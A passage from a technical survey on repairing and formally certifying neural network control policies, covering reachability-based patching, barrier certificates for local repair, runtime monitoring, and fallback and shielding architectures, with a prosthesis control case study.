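A larger gap makes the search deeper because it allows higher speeds. At 30 metres the car can close at up to 77 metres per second and still stop in time, and stopping takes eight decisions. At 100 metres it can close at 141 metres per second, and stopping takes fifteen. Kresse and colleagues report that the larger problem required searches at least 11 steps deep. With 11 possible actions at each step, an 11-step search covers up to 285 billion sequences, and the general search was no longer feasible. Limiting the search to full braking brought the time down to 19 seconds. However, a developer who sets this limit already knows the safe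 response, and few machines have such an obvious one.

At 100 metres, they compared ReachECO with methods that retrain the controller:

| Method | Information supplied | Certified | Time | States with a changed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Exact losing set | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | Collision states | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining the grid controller | Exact losing set | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
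| Retraining a ReLU controller | Exact losing set | Yes | 29 min | 48% |
| STLGym, on a ReLU controller | Collision states | No | 47 s, repair only | 41% |

STLGym continues the original training with a reward for keeping a distance. None of its five runs produced a controller that avoided every collision in simulation, so there was nothing to certify. The first and third rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same type of controller and the same information. In those rows, the patch changed less than a tenth as many states as retraining did. The comparison with the ReLU controller is less direct because that network started with fewer collisions than most of the grid controllers.

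All five repaired controllers received a certificate for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Much of that gain probably comes from avoiding collisions, which carry a 2,000-point penalty each, so it does not show that the cars drove more smoothly.

#### Docking a spacecraft

In Docking2D, a spacecraft approaches a docking point under a speed limit that falls from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.2 at the docking point. The state consists of two position and two velocity variables. In the 2025 edition of an annual closed-loop verification competition, no tool certified the full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues used a larger starting set and followed it for more than 850 one-second steps, until every box of states had reached the dock.

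They certified three controllers, each in 15 to 65 minutes. The first was safe in all sampled runs but needed changes in five cells. The second needed none. The third had violated the speed limit in 24% of runs from the starting set, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

Patching even such a small share of the grid can require a lot of hardware. The patch for the third controller used about 6,400 lookup tables, which nearly doubled the size of the circuit. Patching every cell that could lead to a violation, whether or not the spacecraft ever reaches it, would have taken at least 120,000.

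The second controller shows that a trajectory certificate is local too. The controller passed verification without repair, yet about 4% of sampled runs from a wider circle of starting points broke the speed limit. The certificate covers only runs that start inside the chosen set, and only until the spacecraft reaches the dock within the speed limit, because the analysis treats the task as complete at that point.

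#### A car that passed 1,000 simulated runs

In Car2D, a car starts from a square one metre wide and has to drive around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 runs without a violation, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of its 40,000 cells. Most failures required a search one step deep, but 88 required two steps and seven required three.

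The violation may be real, because the formula for coverage still allows up to 0.3% of starts to fail, at 95% confidence, after 1,000 clean runs from independent starting states. But the enclosures were also crude. The car moves at about one metre per second and makes one decision per second. To cover its movement between decisions, the analysis divides each second into ten parts and adds the distance the car could travel in one part, about 10 centimetres, on every side. If the first check fails, it uses 100 parts and adds about 1 centimetre instead. This refinement does not remove the further error from the enclosure at the end of each step.

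Sampled trajectories almost never entered some of the repaired cells, so the car may not have needed those changes. But changing 39 cells has little downside, and it gives the developer a proof rather than just a clean test record.

#### Limits

The three tests have two or four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the main open problem. Their enclosures are specific to each benchmark, so a new machine requires new ones. A developer with an ordinary ReLU policy would first have to train a grid controller to replace it. The obstacle for the prosthesis is more basic. Its dynamics would have to include the person walking on it, and nobody has a model that encloses everything a person might do.

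The work is also a recent preprint, and no independent group has yet reported replicating it. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they first derived the enclosures for movement between decisions with the help of generative AI, and say they then checked them. Soundness depends on these enclosures, so anyone relying on a certificate should recheck them first.

### Repairing trajectories without losing earlier proofs

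ReachECO certifies the whole starting set or returns "unknown". Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) allow partial success in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*. They divide the starting states into small regions and run Verisig, a sound closed-loop verifier, on each one. The repair must then correct as many failing regions as possible without causing any region that passed to fail.

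Their method, ISAR, gives each simulated run a score ρ, which is positive if the run meets its requirement. For an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe, ρ is the smallest distance from either limit during the run. ISAR changes the network's weights at random and looks for a higher value of

(average ρ in the failing region) + λ × (average log ρ in the protected regions),

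where λ sets the weight given to protection. The logarithm falls steeply as ρ approaches zero, so the search avoids changes that bring protected runs close to failure. ISAR also rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail. Once the search ends, Verisig checks all the regions again.

Unlike ReachECO, ISAR works on ordinary networks with smooth activation functions. Lu and colleagues tested it on the underwater vehicle, with 2,000 starting regions, and on mountain car, with 900. Mountain car is a standard exercise in which a weak car has to roll backwards to gather speed before it can climb a hill. In both tests, every verified region stayed verified. ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the vehicle and just under a quarter for mountain car (the paper gives both 23.5% and 23.9%).

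The preserved regions have proofs, but a region counts as repaired if 100 sampled starting states all succeed, even if Verisig cannot prove it. ISAR also does not guarantee preservation in advance, because its search protects only samples. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a protected region could fail the final check, although none did in their tests.

Without the safeguards, the repair broke 9 verified regions for the underwater vehicle and 29 for mountain car, though it took less than half a minute instead of 26 minutes for the vehicle and 6 for mountain car. Other repair methods did far worse on mountain car. Two that learn from demonstrations, including Majd and colleagues' repair of a single layer, lost about 90% of the verified regions. These two had little to learn from, because the program that supplied the demonstrations had succeeded from only two of 8,173 failing starts. For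 the underwater vehicle, they had 471 successful demonstrations, and neither method broke a verified region.

Verification takes far longer than the repair. Verisig averaged 6 minutes per region for the vehicle and 33 minutes for mountain car. One pass over all the regions therefore takes about 200 and 490 processor-hours, respectively, and the method needs two passes. Verisig can check the regions in parallel, but smaller regions soon require a lot of computation, even for the vehicle's policy, which has only two inputs.

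### Proofs for policies that choose from a list of actions

Boxes suit machines that move through continuous space. For policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann) groups states by the conditions they satisfy. The method, policy predicate abstraction, links one group to another only if the policy's chosen action in some state of the first group leads to a state in the second. If no chain of links connects the starting states to the unsafe ones, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

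In a version of the 10-litre tank, for example, the content x is a whole number of litres, and x = 11 means that the tank has overflowed. The policy adds a litre when x is at most 7 and removes one when x is 8 or 9, but it mistakenly adds one when x is 10. If the tank starts empty, the content rises to 8 and then alternates between 7 and 8.

The single condition x ≤ 10 gives two groups, and the first has a link to overflow because of the mistake at 10. The program tries to follow this link from the real starting state, but adding a litre to an empty tank gives 1, not 11. The link is therefore a false alarm, so the program adds a second condition, x ≤ 9, which puts 10 in its own group. The tank could reach 10 only if the policy added a litre at 9, but the policy removes one there. No chain to overflow remains, so the closed loop is safe.

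A check of outputs alone would have reported a real violation at x = 10. So a policy can give a bad output at some input and still control the system safely, as long as the system never reaches that input.

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice of new conditions. The method also has to handle a second kind of false alarm, in which the system does reach a state where the suspicious action would be dangerous, but the policy chooses a different action there. The program then adds conditions that separate this state from the one that produced the link. In the paper's experiments, no other approach proved any policy safe.

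In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to choose better conditions by identifying which state variables influence the policy's decision. This sometimes made verification faster, but no version was clearly the best. A later extension, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann), covers systems in which the outcomes of actions have known probabilities.

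In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues also use the method as the last step of a loop that repairs policies made of decision trees instead of neural networks. The loop searches for unsafe runs and traces each one back to its faults, the decisions that took the system from a state where safety was still possible to one where it was not. It then changes the trees as little as possible so that the policy chooses a different action in each state where a fault occurred. Given unlimited time and memory, the loop would always end with a safe policy if the system is finite and such a policy exists.

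Cascioli and colleagues proved safety for only 6 of the 21 problems in their main results, including a logistics task in which the original policy had been unsafe from every starting state. Verification ran out of memory on all three problems with continuous states, although their tests found no remaining unsafe runs. Repair also reduced performance on two block-stacking problems. In one of them, the share of runs in which the policy reached its goal fell from 92% to 37% because the repair caused it to cycle through the same moves.

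## Joining a locally repaired region to the rest of a certified system

A barrier certificate proves safety through conditions on single states and single steps. If a local repair affects only some states, the conditions still hold at all the others, so the developer avoids much of the work of repeating a reachability analysis.

### What a barrier certificate proves

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions, for some constant λ between 0 and 1:

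1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. B(x′) ≤ λB(x) at every state x that is not unsafe, where x′ is the state that follows x under the policy.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the system never reaches an unsafe state. At the start, B is at or below zero. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, condition 2 implies that x is not unsafe, so condition 3 applies and gives B(x′) ≤ λB(x) ≤ 0. By induction, B never becomes positive, so the system is never in an unsafe state. The decay factor λ limits how far a negative value can rise towards zero in one step. With λ = 0.9, a value of −0.5 can rise to at most −0.45.

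The self-correcting machine from the previous section has a simple certificate. With x₂ = 0 and x₁ between 0 and 3, its policy outputs y = 2x₁ − 1.8 and its next state is ½x₁ + 1. Suppose it starts with x₁ between 0 and 1, and states with x₁ above 2.4, where y exceeds 3, are unsafe. Then B(x) = x₁ − 2.4 is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Because B(x′) = ½B(x) − 0.2, condition 3 also holds, with λ = ½.

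Condition 3 at a state depends only on the policy's output at that state. After a repair that changes the output at only some inputs, such as a REASSURE patch, the developer has to recheck condition 3 only at those inputs. In the example, condition 3 holds wherever y is at least 2x₁ − 2.6, so a patch can lower the output by up to 0.8 without invalidating the certificate. After a repair that changes the weights, the developer can no longer limit the recheck to some inputs.

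### A new obstacle and a second certificate

Lv and colleagues address a harder case, in which a new obstacle appears after deployment. Conditions 1 and 3 still hold, because the obstacle changes neither the starting states nor how the system moves. Condition 2 can fail, but only at the states the obstacle occupies. In the example, if the states with x₁ from 1.6 to 1.7 become forbidden, B should be positive there but is between −0.8 and −0.7. The old policy is also no longer safe, because a machine that starts at 0.4 moves to 1.2 and then to 1.6.

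Lv and colleagues put a box, the repair region, around the obstacle. Outside it, they keep the old policy and the old certificate B. Inside it, they use a local policy, which may be the same as the old one, and a local certificate B_new with its own decay factor λ′. The local certificate has three similar conditions:

- B_new(x) ≤ 0 at every state where the system can enter the region.
- B_new(x) > 0 at every state in the new obstacle.
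- B_new(x′) ≤ λ′B_new(x) at every other state in the region.

The combined certificate V equals B outside the region and αB_new inside it, where α is a positive scaling factor. The developer can choose α freely because multiplying a certificate by a positive number does not change whether it satisfies its conditions. Scaling is usually necessary because the two functions are calculated separately and their values may differ greatly in size.

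Certificates made of several functions are not new. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) uses one function for each mode of a system that switches between modes, with extra conditions on the switches. Lv and colleagues likewise need extra conditions for steps that cross the border of the repair region:

Entry: α × (largest B_new just after entry) ≤ λ × (smallest B just before entry)

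Exit: (largest B just after exit) ≤ αλ′ × (smallest B_new just before exit)

These two conditions complete the proof. The old certificate covers steps that stay outside the repair region, the local certificate covers steps that stay inside it, and the crossing conditions cover steps that enter or leave it. Every step is one of these kinds, so V satisfies condition 3 everywhere. The proof also requires the starting states and the old unsafe states to lie outside the region.

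### Working through the crossing conditions

Suppose that both decay factors are 0.9 and that the developer has found these ranges:

| Moment | Certificate | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| Just before entry | B | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Just after entry | B_new | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Just before exit | B_new | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Just after exit | B | at most −0.3 |

The entry condition is −0.1α ≤ 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45, so α must be at least 4.5. The exit condition is −0.3 ≤ 0.9 × (−0.05)α = −0.045α, so α can be at most about 6.7. Any value between these limits joins the two certificates. With α = 5, for example, V is at most −0.5 after entry (the condition requires at most −0.45) and at most −0.3 after exit (the condition requires at most −0.225).

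If B could be as high as −0.2 after exit, the upper limit on α would fall to about 4.4, below the lower limit of 4.5. No α would then satisfy both conditions, and the verification would fail.

Loose bounds can cause the same failure. Lv and colleagues evaluate each certificate at grid points and widen the range of values by Lη at both ends, where L is the certificate's Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast its value can change) and η is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. If the values in the table came straight from the grid points, widening each range by 0.01 at both ends would narrow the interval for α to between 5.1 and 5.4. Widening by 0.02 would leave no valid α, even though the system would be the same.

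A repaired system can be safe even when the interval for α is empty. The entry condition compares the worst value before entry with the worst value after it, even if no single step links the two. The entry and exit conditions are also both stricter than safety requires, because the induction only needs V to stay at or below zero. In the failed example, B_new is at most −0.1 after entry and B is at most −0.2 after exit. Both are negative, so the system is safe even though no α exists. A developer who finds an empty interval should check these signs before discarding the repair.

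### Three stages of repair

To find B_new quickly, Lv and colleagues reuse an existing neural certificate as a template. The template's last layer computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the earlier layers and w is the last layer's weights. They stretch and shift the new repair region to fit the region the template covers, keep φ, and look for new weights w. For a fixed policy, all three local conditions are linear in w, as the constraints were linear when a repair changed only a policy's output layer.

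The conditions have to hold at infinitely many states, so Lv and colleagues impose them at grid points with a safety margin. For the entry and obstacle conditions, the margin is

W × L_φ × L_T × η,

where W limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and L_φ and L_T are the Lipschitz constants of φ and of the map between the regions. For the decay condition, the margin is larger by a factor of

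L_f(1 + L_π) + λ′,

where L_f and L_π are the constants of the dynamics and the policy, because a small change of state also changes the action and the next state. If L_f = 1, L_π = 2 and λ′ = 0.9, this factor is 3.9. Any weights that satisfy the conditions with these margins at the grid points satisfy the original conditions at every state in between. Halving η halves the margins but requires about 4 times as many grid points with two state variables, and 64 times as many with six.

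The repair then has up to three stages:

1. Keep the template's policy and solve a linear program for the weights w. The program allows violations but minimises their sum. If the sum is zero, the local certificate is valid.
2. If the sum is positive, adjust the policy by gradient descent to reduce it, and solve the linear program again after each adjustment. This continues until the sum is zero or the time runs out.
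3. Train a new policy and a new certificate from scratch, but only for the repair region.

Whichever stage succeeds, a separate step computes the crossing states and checks the entry and exit conditions. The local policy can differ from the old one, so the combined policy's output may jump at the border of the region. The crossing conditions account for this jump in the proof, but the jump could still be a problem for a motor.

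### Four benchmarks with five obstacles each

Lv and colleagues tested the method on mountain car, a pendulum, and two problems, B1 and B2, from lecture notes on nonlinear control. They added five randomly placed obstacles to each, one after another, and the repair succeeded in all 20 cases. For comparison, they retrained the policy and the certificate from scratch for the whole state space, with a limit of two hours.

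| Benchmark | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 to 15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 to 54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28 to 29 s |
| Pendulum | Timed out | 932 s | 83 to 86 s |

Full retraining timed out for every later obstacle, so the reported speed-up of 17.3 is an average over only three comparisons (22, 26 and 3.5). Two higher learning rates did not help the retraining. However, all these runs started from scratch, and continuing from the old networks might have been faster. The median repair took 29 seconds, but slow first repairs on mountain car and the pendulum raised the mean to 99 seconds.

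The first stage was enough for 15 of the 20 obstacles. Three needed the second stage, and two needed local retraining. Lv and colleagues also timed local retraining on the obstacles that did not need it, and it succeeded every time, in 173 to 715 seconds. The method therefore seems to succeed where full retraining fails because it restricts the problem to a small region, while reusing the old certificate mainly saves time.

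Whether this reuse works can depend on the choice of template. On mountain car and the pendulum, the first two stages timed out for every obstacle when they started from the original certificate, but the first stage solved all the remaining cases when it started from a certificate already repaired for an earlier obstacle.

After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals over 1,000 simulations, with a 50-point penalty for each collision. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because a detour usually takes longer than the direct route.

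#### How large the region should be

By default, the repair region extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side. An obstacle from 2 to 3 gives a region from 0 to 5. For the third obstacle in each benchmark, Lv and colleagues varied this extension and recorded the repair time, without the final check of the crossings:

| Extension compared with the default | B1 | B2 | Mountain car | Pendulum |
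|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 times | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 0.8 times | Failed | Failed | 8.2 s | 10.5 s |
| Default | 11.0 s | 8.9 s | 11.9 s | 14.5 s |
| 1.2 times | 17.2 s | 12.5 s | 95.0 s | 159.8 s |
| 1.4 times | 92.4 s | 95.4 s | 402.5 s | 862.6 s |

The last two times in the bottom row are for local retraining alone, after the first two stages had failed.

Even local retraining failed in the smallest regions. One likely reason is that the new policy takes over only after the system has entered the losing set, where no action can prevent a collision. A larger region gives the policy more room to act, but it contains more grid points, so the certificate has to meet its conditions at more states. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a small region and enlarging it if the repair or the final check fails.

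The region has to stay clear of the starting states and the old unsafe states, so it has less room to grow when these are nearby. Repair regions must not overlap, and the system must not be able to move from one to another in a single step. Lv and colleagues suggest treating obstacles that are too close together as one larger obstacle.

### What the guarantee assumes

The method needs a model of the dynamics, because the linear program calculates the next state at every grid point. It also needs Lipschitz constants that are true upper bounds. If one is too low, the margins may be too small and the proof fails. If they are much too high, the linear program may have no solution.

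The model moves in discrete steps, and the certificate covers only the states at those steps. In the earlier example, a machine that starts at 0 moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. No step ends between 1.6 and 1.7, so by this definition the machine avoids the obstacle there, but a physical machine would pass through it. Enlarging the obstacle by the distance the machine can travel in one step would prevent this. ReachECO avoids the problem by enclosing the movement between decisions.

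Another system has to detect the obstacle and report its position. Lv and colleagues do not model perception errors, but suggest treating the obstacle as larger than it is if the error has a known limit. They also assume that the obstacle does not move. The guarantee begins only when the repair is complete, which took between 11 seconds and 15 minutes in the tests. Until then, the machine has to stop or rely on a shield or fallback controller.

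The requirement for an initial certificate rules out many repaired policies. A policy with proofs only about its outputs does not have one. Even on these small benchmarks, computing the original certificate took 10 to 21 minutes.

Finally, the developer has to compute the states where the system enters and leaves the region. This requires a reachability analysis of the repaired system, because the new policy can change where a trajectory leaves the region and whether it comes back. The check took 1 to 72 seconds in the tests. On a larger system, the analysis may have to enclose the crossing states in much larger sets. The proof would still be sound, but the wider ranges could mean that no α is valid.

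### Repair guided by monitoring the running system

Without a model of the dynamics, a developer can still observe the system and see where a certificate's conditions fail. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use such observations to retrain both the policy and the certificate. Their first monitor flags states that are unsafe or violate one of the certificate's conditions. To check the condition on how the certificate's value changes, it compares the values at successive observations. A second monitor estimates how soon a violation could occur, assuming a limit on acceleration, and flags states where the estimate crosses a chosen threshold. The flagged states become new training data.

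Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original policy kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining on unsafe states alone raised this to 96.61%, and retraining on the states flagged by the first monitor raised it to 99.13%, even though that monitor found fewer violations (548 against 878). Certificate violations are probably more useful as training data because they can reveal a bad decision before it leads to an unsafe state.

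The repaired certificate is still not a proof. Its condition on how the value changes held 91% of the time after the repair, up from 45% before, so it still failed at many observed states. Yu and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee correctness and could make a policy worse, although this never happened in their tests. They recommend it for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

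If the developer has a model, a monitor can provide short-term proofs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, enclose all the states the system could reach within a short time and check the certificate only there. In their example, a grid over a six-dimensional space with 100 points along each dimension needs a trillion points, but a single trajectory about as long as one side of the grid needs only about 100.

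Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that has six state variables, approaches another satellite and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. For one neural certificate, with eight layers of 16 units, full verification had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. It found violations in 5 of 323 runs when checking 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when checking 20 seconds ahead. A violation can be a false alarm, and a result with no violations applies only to the next few seconds of the current run. They suggest using the violations as training data for repair, as Yu and colleagues do.

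Random disturbances make monitoring harder, because condition 3 then concerns the average next value of B and one bad step cannot disprove it. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, accumulate evidence over many steps. In their version, B is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most B's starting value.

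Their monitor starts a score at 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by 1 + sδ, where δ is the change in B and s is a stake chosen using only earlier observations. If the certificate is valid, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 during a run is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the certificate is wrong. With the largest stake that is always allowed, s = 1/B, the score is the current value of B divided by its starting value. Cao and colleagues use a more flexible rule that sets the stake to zero while B has recently been falling, so that an early fall does not hide a later rise.

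Cao and colleagues tested this rule on a system with an invalid certificate. The rule raised alarms more often than a valid certificate would allow from 78% of the sampled starting states, compared with 24% for the simpler rule. Before repair, 42.88% of runs became unsafe. After they retrained the policy and the certificate on the recorded runs, that share fell to 0.04%, and the monitor raised no more alarms.

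Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm with deliberately introduced faults. Correcting the policy's actions reduced unsafe runs from 46.11% to 0.56% and raised the share of completed tasks from 6.67% to 56.11%, but these runs used the same starting states before and after the update, so they provide little evidence about other situations. They also caution that retraining on counterexamples cannot guarantee a valid certificate in a random environment, and that a lack of alarms does not prove that a certificate is valid.

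Monitoring can also test the model used in a local repair that comes with a proof, such as that of Lv and colleagues. At every step, the monitor checks that V(x′) ≤ λV(x), where x′ is the state after the step. Inside the repair region, it uses λ′ instead of λ. If the system has no random disturbances and the state measurements are accurate, a single violation shows that the model or one of the Lipschitz constants is wrong. The developer can then correct it and repeat the repair.

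## What to do when an input falls outside the certified neighbourhoods

Even a certificate with good coverage leaves out some inputs, and the machine still needs a command for them. One solution is to run a check before every decision. If the input lies in a certified region, the repaired policy π chooses the command. Otherwise a simpler controller φ, the fallback, takes over. With C for all the certified regions together, the machine follows

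y = π(x) if x is in C, and y = φ(x) if it is not.

This combination meets an output constraint Ψ everywhere, provided that the fallback does:

- If x is in C, the output is π(x), and the certificate proves Ψ(x, π(x)).
- If x is not in C, the output is φ(x), and Ψ(x, φ(x)) holds by assumption.

In the running example, y = R(x₁ + x₂) + R(x₁ − x₂) − 1.8 must stay between −1 and 3. The fallback y = 0 satisfies both limits, so using it for every input outside the certified neighbourhoods extends the local certificate to a global guarantee. The repaired policy alone met both limits on only 51% of the domain.

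The drawback is that the fallback may be in control most of the time. With a single certified neighbourhood of radius 0.4, the fallback covers more than 98% of the domain. The rectangle with x₁ from 0.4 to 2.4 and x₂ from −2.4 to 2.4 also meets both limits, and certifying it reduces the fallback's share to 73%. The policy would have been safe on about a third of that remainder.

For the prosthesis, a fallback of y = 0 would break the rate limit whenever the previous command y′ is more than 2 degrees from zero. A better fallback repeats y′, unless y′ lies between 1 and 3 while the thigh angle is in its band, in which case it moves to whichever of 1 and 3 is nearer. This fallback meets the if-then rule, changes the command by at most 1 degree, and stays within the output range if y′ did. Unlike a ReLU policy, the combination of policy and fallback does not have to be continuous, so it can meet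 this rule throughout the band with commands on both sides of the gap.

### What the two-line proof leaves open

At (2.4, 0) the policy outputs 3, and just to the right the fallback outputs 0. Noisy readings near this border could flip the command back and forth at every step. The developer can prevent this by still switching to the fallback at a distance of 0.4 from the centre, but letting the policy resume only when the input is back within 0.3. The proof still holds because the policy never acts outside C.

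Blending the two commands removes the jump altogether. Let s fall from 1 to 0 as the distance from the centre grows from 0.3 to 0.4, and use

y = sπ(x) + (1 − s)φ(x).

A weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 3 is also between −1 and 3, so the constraint still holds. But the output now drops from 2.8 to 0 over a distance of 0.1, which is about 14 times as steep as the policy. Blending also fails for the if-then rule, since 0 and 4 are both allowed but their average, 2, is not.

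A fallback can also satisfy the output constraint and still drive the machine out of its domain. If a disturbance pushes the self-correcting machine, x₁ → x₁ − 0.25(y − 2.2), to (2.5, 0), the policy would output 3.2, a small violation, and x₁ would return to 2.25. The fallback y = 0 would instead move x₁ to 3.05, outside the domain, and further away at each later step. Outputting 3 whenever x₁ is too high would bring it back without violating the constraint, but the same output would drive x₁ further away if it were too low, so a good fallback for this machine has to depend on the state.

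Control may also never return to the policy. The rate-limited prosthesis policy has the ten previous commands among its inputs, and these are all the same once the fallback has held the ankle still for a tenth of a second. Recordings of normal walking will rarely contain ten identical commands in a row, so the input could stay outside every neighbourhood even after the wearer is moving normally again. The developer should record some recoveries from the fallback and certify neighbourhoods around those too.

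The check tests the sensor reading, which may be wrong. If the thigh sensor sticks at 5 degrees, the faulty input can pass. A command of 2 is allowed at 5 degrees, but it breaks the if-then rule if the real angle is −1. The fixed output range still holds because it does not depend on the angle.

### The simplex architecture and shielding

Engineers paired unproven controllers with simple, trusted ones before they adapted the design to neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes this design, the simplex architecture, as a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. It was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while a system was running, so a newly repaired policy is close to its intended use. The safe controller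 often just brings the system to a halt. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it does not need to do the same job as the main controller.

The switching rule has to suit the particular system. One rule that gives a guarantee over time uses a set S that is invariant under the fallback, meaning that the fallback keeps the system in S once it is there. Before each step, the monitor predicts the state that the policy's command would lead to. If that state is in S, the system executes the command. Otherwise, the fallback acts. A system that starts in S therefore never leaves it.

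In the cruise control benchmark, full braking avoids a collision if the gap exceeds v²/200 metres, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Suppose the car is closing at 70 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres. If the policy holds that speed for the next 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 23 metres, but the car then needs more than 24.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore brakes now, so that after 0.1 seconds the gap is 23.5 metres and the stopping distance is 18 metres. If it waited until the car entered the losing set, braking could no longer prevent a collision.

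When the next state is uncertain, the monitor can compute a set that contains every possible next state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes real-time reachability, which does this within the computing time available on the machine. Either way, the guarantee comes from the fallback, the model of the machine and the monitor, so the policy doesn't need a certificate. A certified policy is still useful if it means the monitor intervenes less often.

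A known weakness of the design is that it intervenes too often. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Neural Simplex, which uses a neural network as the main controller, passes some information from the safe controller back to the network to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. If the same obstacle would otherwise trigger the fallback on every trip, the policy and its barrier certificate can instead be repaired with Lv and colleagues' method. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the idea to perception. This matters for the stuck thigh sensor because a fallback that relies on the same faulty reading gives no protection, while one that uses a different type of sensor might.

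A shield blocks individual unsafe commands instead of handing over control. For a constraint on a single output, it works much like a clamp and replaces the command only if π(x) breaks the constraint. In the running example, a shield would intervene on 49% of the domain, compared with 73% for the membership check. It gives the same global guarantee without a certificate.

This is a serious objection to using membership checks for simple output constraints. For those constraints, a local certificate is mainly useful before deployment, because the developer can use it to see where the shield will never interfere. A membership check is more useful when a single command is not enough to determine whether the policy meets its specification. For example, if a certificate covers whole trajectories from certain starting states, the machine has to check that it is starting from one of those states.

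### Exact tests and statistical detectors

For a box-shaped neighbourhood with centre c, the membership test is

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input i.

The test has to use the same scaled numbers as the policy. It also has to include any extra conditions the verifier assumed, such as limits on the difference between neighbouring readings. Making each box slightly smaller than the certified one prevents a rounding error from letting in an input from outside.

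With 60,000 neighbourhoods and 40 inputs, one decision could take up to 2.4 million comparisons, or 240 million per second at the prosthesis's rate. The small processor in a wearable device might be too slow for that. In practice, most neighbourhoods can be ruled out after checking the first few inputs, and a search tree can rule out many at once.

Out-of-distribution monitors check whether new inputs are similar enough to the training data (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). In one design, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its inputs) detects whether a predicted future state is unfamiliar.

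Such a detector does not preserve the proof, because it may accept inputs outside C. In the running example, a detector that accepts every input within a straight-line distance of 0.5 from (2, 0) would accept (2.45, 0), where the output is 3.1. Similarity to the training data is also weak evidence that a repaired policy is safe. Majd and colleagues took their repair samples from the original training data, and the unrepaired policy violated the constraint on some of them.

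A detector's miss rate usually describes how often it accepts inputs unlike its training data, but the developer needs to know how often it accepts inputs outside C. Suppose that 5% of the 60,000 inputs in a ten-minute walk lie outside C, and that a detector misses 1% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The policy would then give 30 commands without a proof, and the fallback would needlessly replace it 570 times. These rates are invented, but a detector with 99% accuracy is a poor substitute for an exact test when it makes 100 decisions a second.

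A detector is still useful alongside the exact test. If the policy acts only when both accept the input, every accepted input is in C and the proof still applies. If acceptance by either one is enough, the policy may act on inputs outside C, which the proof doesn't cover. The detector may pick up a faulty sensor whose individual readings all look normal, or a gradual shift in the data as a whole. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends monitoring at several levels, including the sensor data and the policy's outputs and response time.

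### The prosthesis walking test

In the ten-minute walking test, the adapter that let the volunteer wear the prosthesis changed their gait, so the repaired policies received inputs unlike their training data. Majd and colleagues plotted the commands over time and coloured each by the normalised Euclidean distance between its input and the nearest repair sample.

The commands stayed within the limits even for inputs far from the repair samples. In the offline plots, the amount by which outputs exceeded the limits also stayed close to zero as the distance from those samples grew. The solver guarantees only that the 150 repair samples are corrected, so these results are encouraging evidence that the repair did more than that.

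The plot measures distance from repair samples, whether or not a verifier had proved anything around them, so it is not evidence that the inputs were inside certified neighbourhoods. Euclidean distance also does not determine whether a point is inside a box. If a network has 40 inputs and a point is at distance 1 from a sample, the largest single difference can be anywhere from 0.16 (if all the inputs differ equally) to 1 (if only one does), so the point could be inside or outside a neighbourhood with ε = 0.5.

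The test is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a stride takes about a second, the volunteer took about 600. Even if the strides were independent, recording no violations would only show, at 95% confidence, that violations occur in fewer than 0.5% of strides, or about three every ten minutes. This bound applies to one able-bodied person under the test conditions. The plot also omits the unrepaired policy, so it is unclear how often that policy would have broken the limits on the same walk.

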